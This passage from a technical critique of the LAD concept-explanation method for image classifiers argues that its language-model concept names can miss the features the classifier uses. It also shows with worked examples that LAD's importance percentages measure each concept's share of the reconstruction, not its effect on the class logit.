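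A stricter test would compare the maps with parts that people have outlined. *DisParQ* (2026), which names visual concepts after learning them, checks whether the names match the object or part labels of the regions they describe. Some ImageNet pictures already have part labels, so one could measure how much of the "pointy ears" map falls on ears.

### Features missing from the vocabulary

Even a correctly placed name may not describe what the classifier uses. The language model receives the class name but not the classifier, so for the class "cat" it lists what cats usually look like. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) makes a similar point about captioning models, which are built to describe pictures rather than explain a classifier's decision.

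For example, a language model asked about white railway signals would be unlikely to suggest the border distortion that Fel examined with CRAFT. LAD would have to put the activations for that distortion into the residual or into directions with names such as "metal pole", where a user would have little reason to look for them. TCAV has the same limitation.

According to Akash and colleagues, concepts that don't fit the classifier's evidence receive small weights, so only concepts "causally aligned with the decision" remain. But as with ordinary NMF, the fit in step 6 doesn't use the head, so "long whiskers" can get a large direction even if whiskers don't affect the head's output.

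### Share of the reconstruction and effect on the logit

LAD ranks the concepts in a picture by importance and prints a percentage next to each name. For concept k, this is

‖u_k‖ ‖w_k‖ / (‖u_1‖ ‖w_1‖ + … + ‖u_r‖ ‖w_r‖),

where u_k contains the concept's strengths at all positions and w_k is its direction. The formula contains neither the head nor a class, so the percentage describes the concept's share of the reconstruction and would be the same whatever the classifier predicted.

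In the running example, the strengths are 1 and 0.5 and the two directions are equally long, so the shares are 67% and 33%. But concept 2 adds nothing to the logit of the predicted class, A, and adds 0.5 to the logit of class B. It therefore counts against predicting A, and a user who read "33%" as part of the reason for that prediction would be wrong.

The percentage also depends on how a concept is spread over the picture. Suppose one concept has a strength of 49 at a single position and another has 1 at all 49 positions, and their directions are the same length. Both have an average strength of 1, and a head with average pooling receives only the average. But ‖u_k‖ is 49 for the first and 7 for the second, so if there are no other concepts, LAD reports 87.5% and 12.5%. This favours small parts over backgrounds and textures, even if their effects on the logit are equal.

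The networks in the main comparison have linear heads, so LAD could instead report ICE's contribution, which is the pooled strength times (WᵀH)_kc for class c. Benou and Riklin Raviv report a similar quantity, the class weight times the concept's standardised activation, but their weights come from a newly trained final layer.
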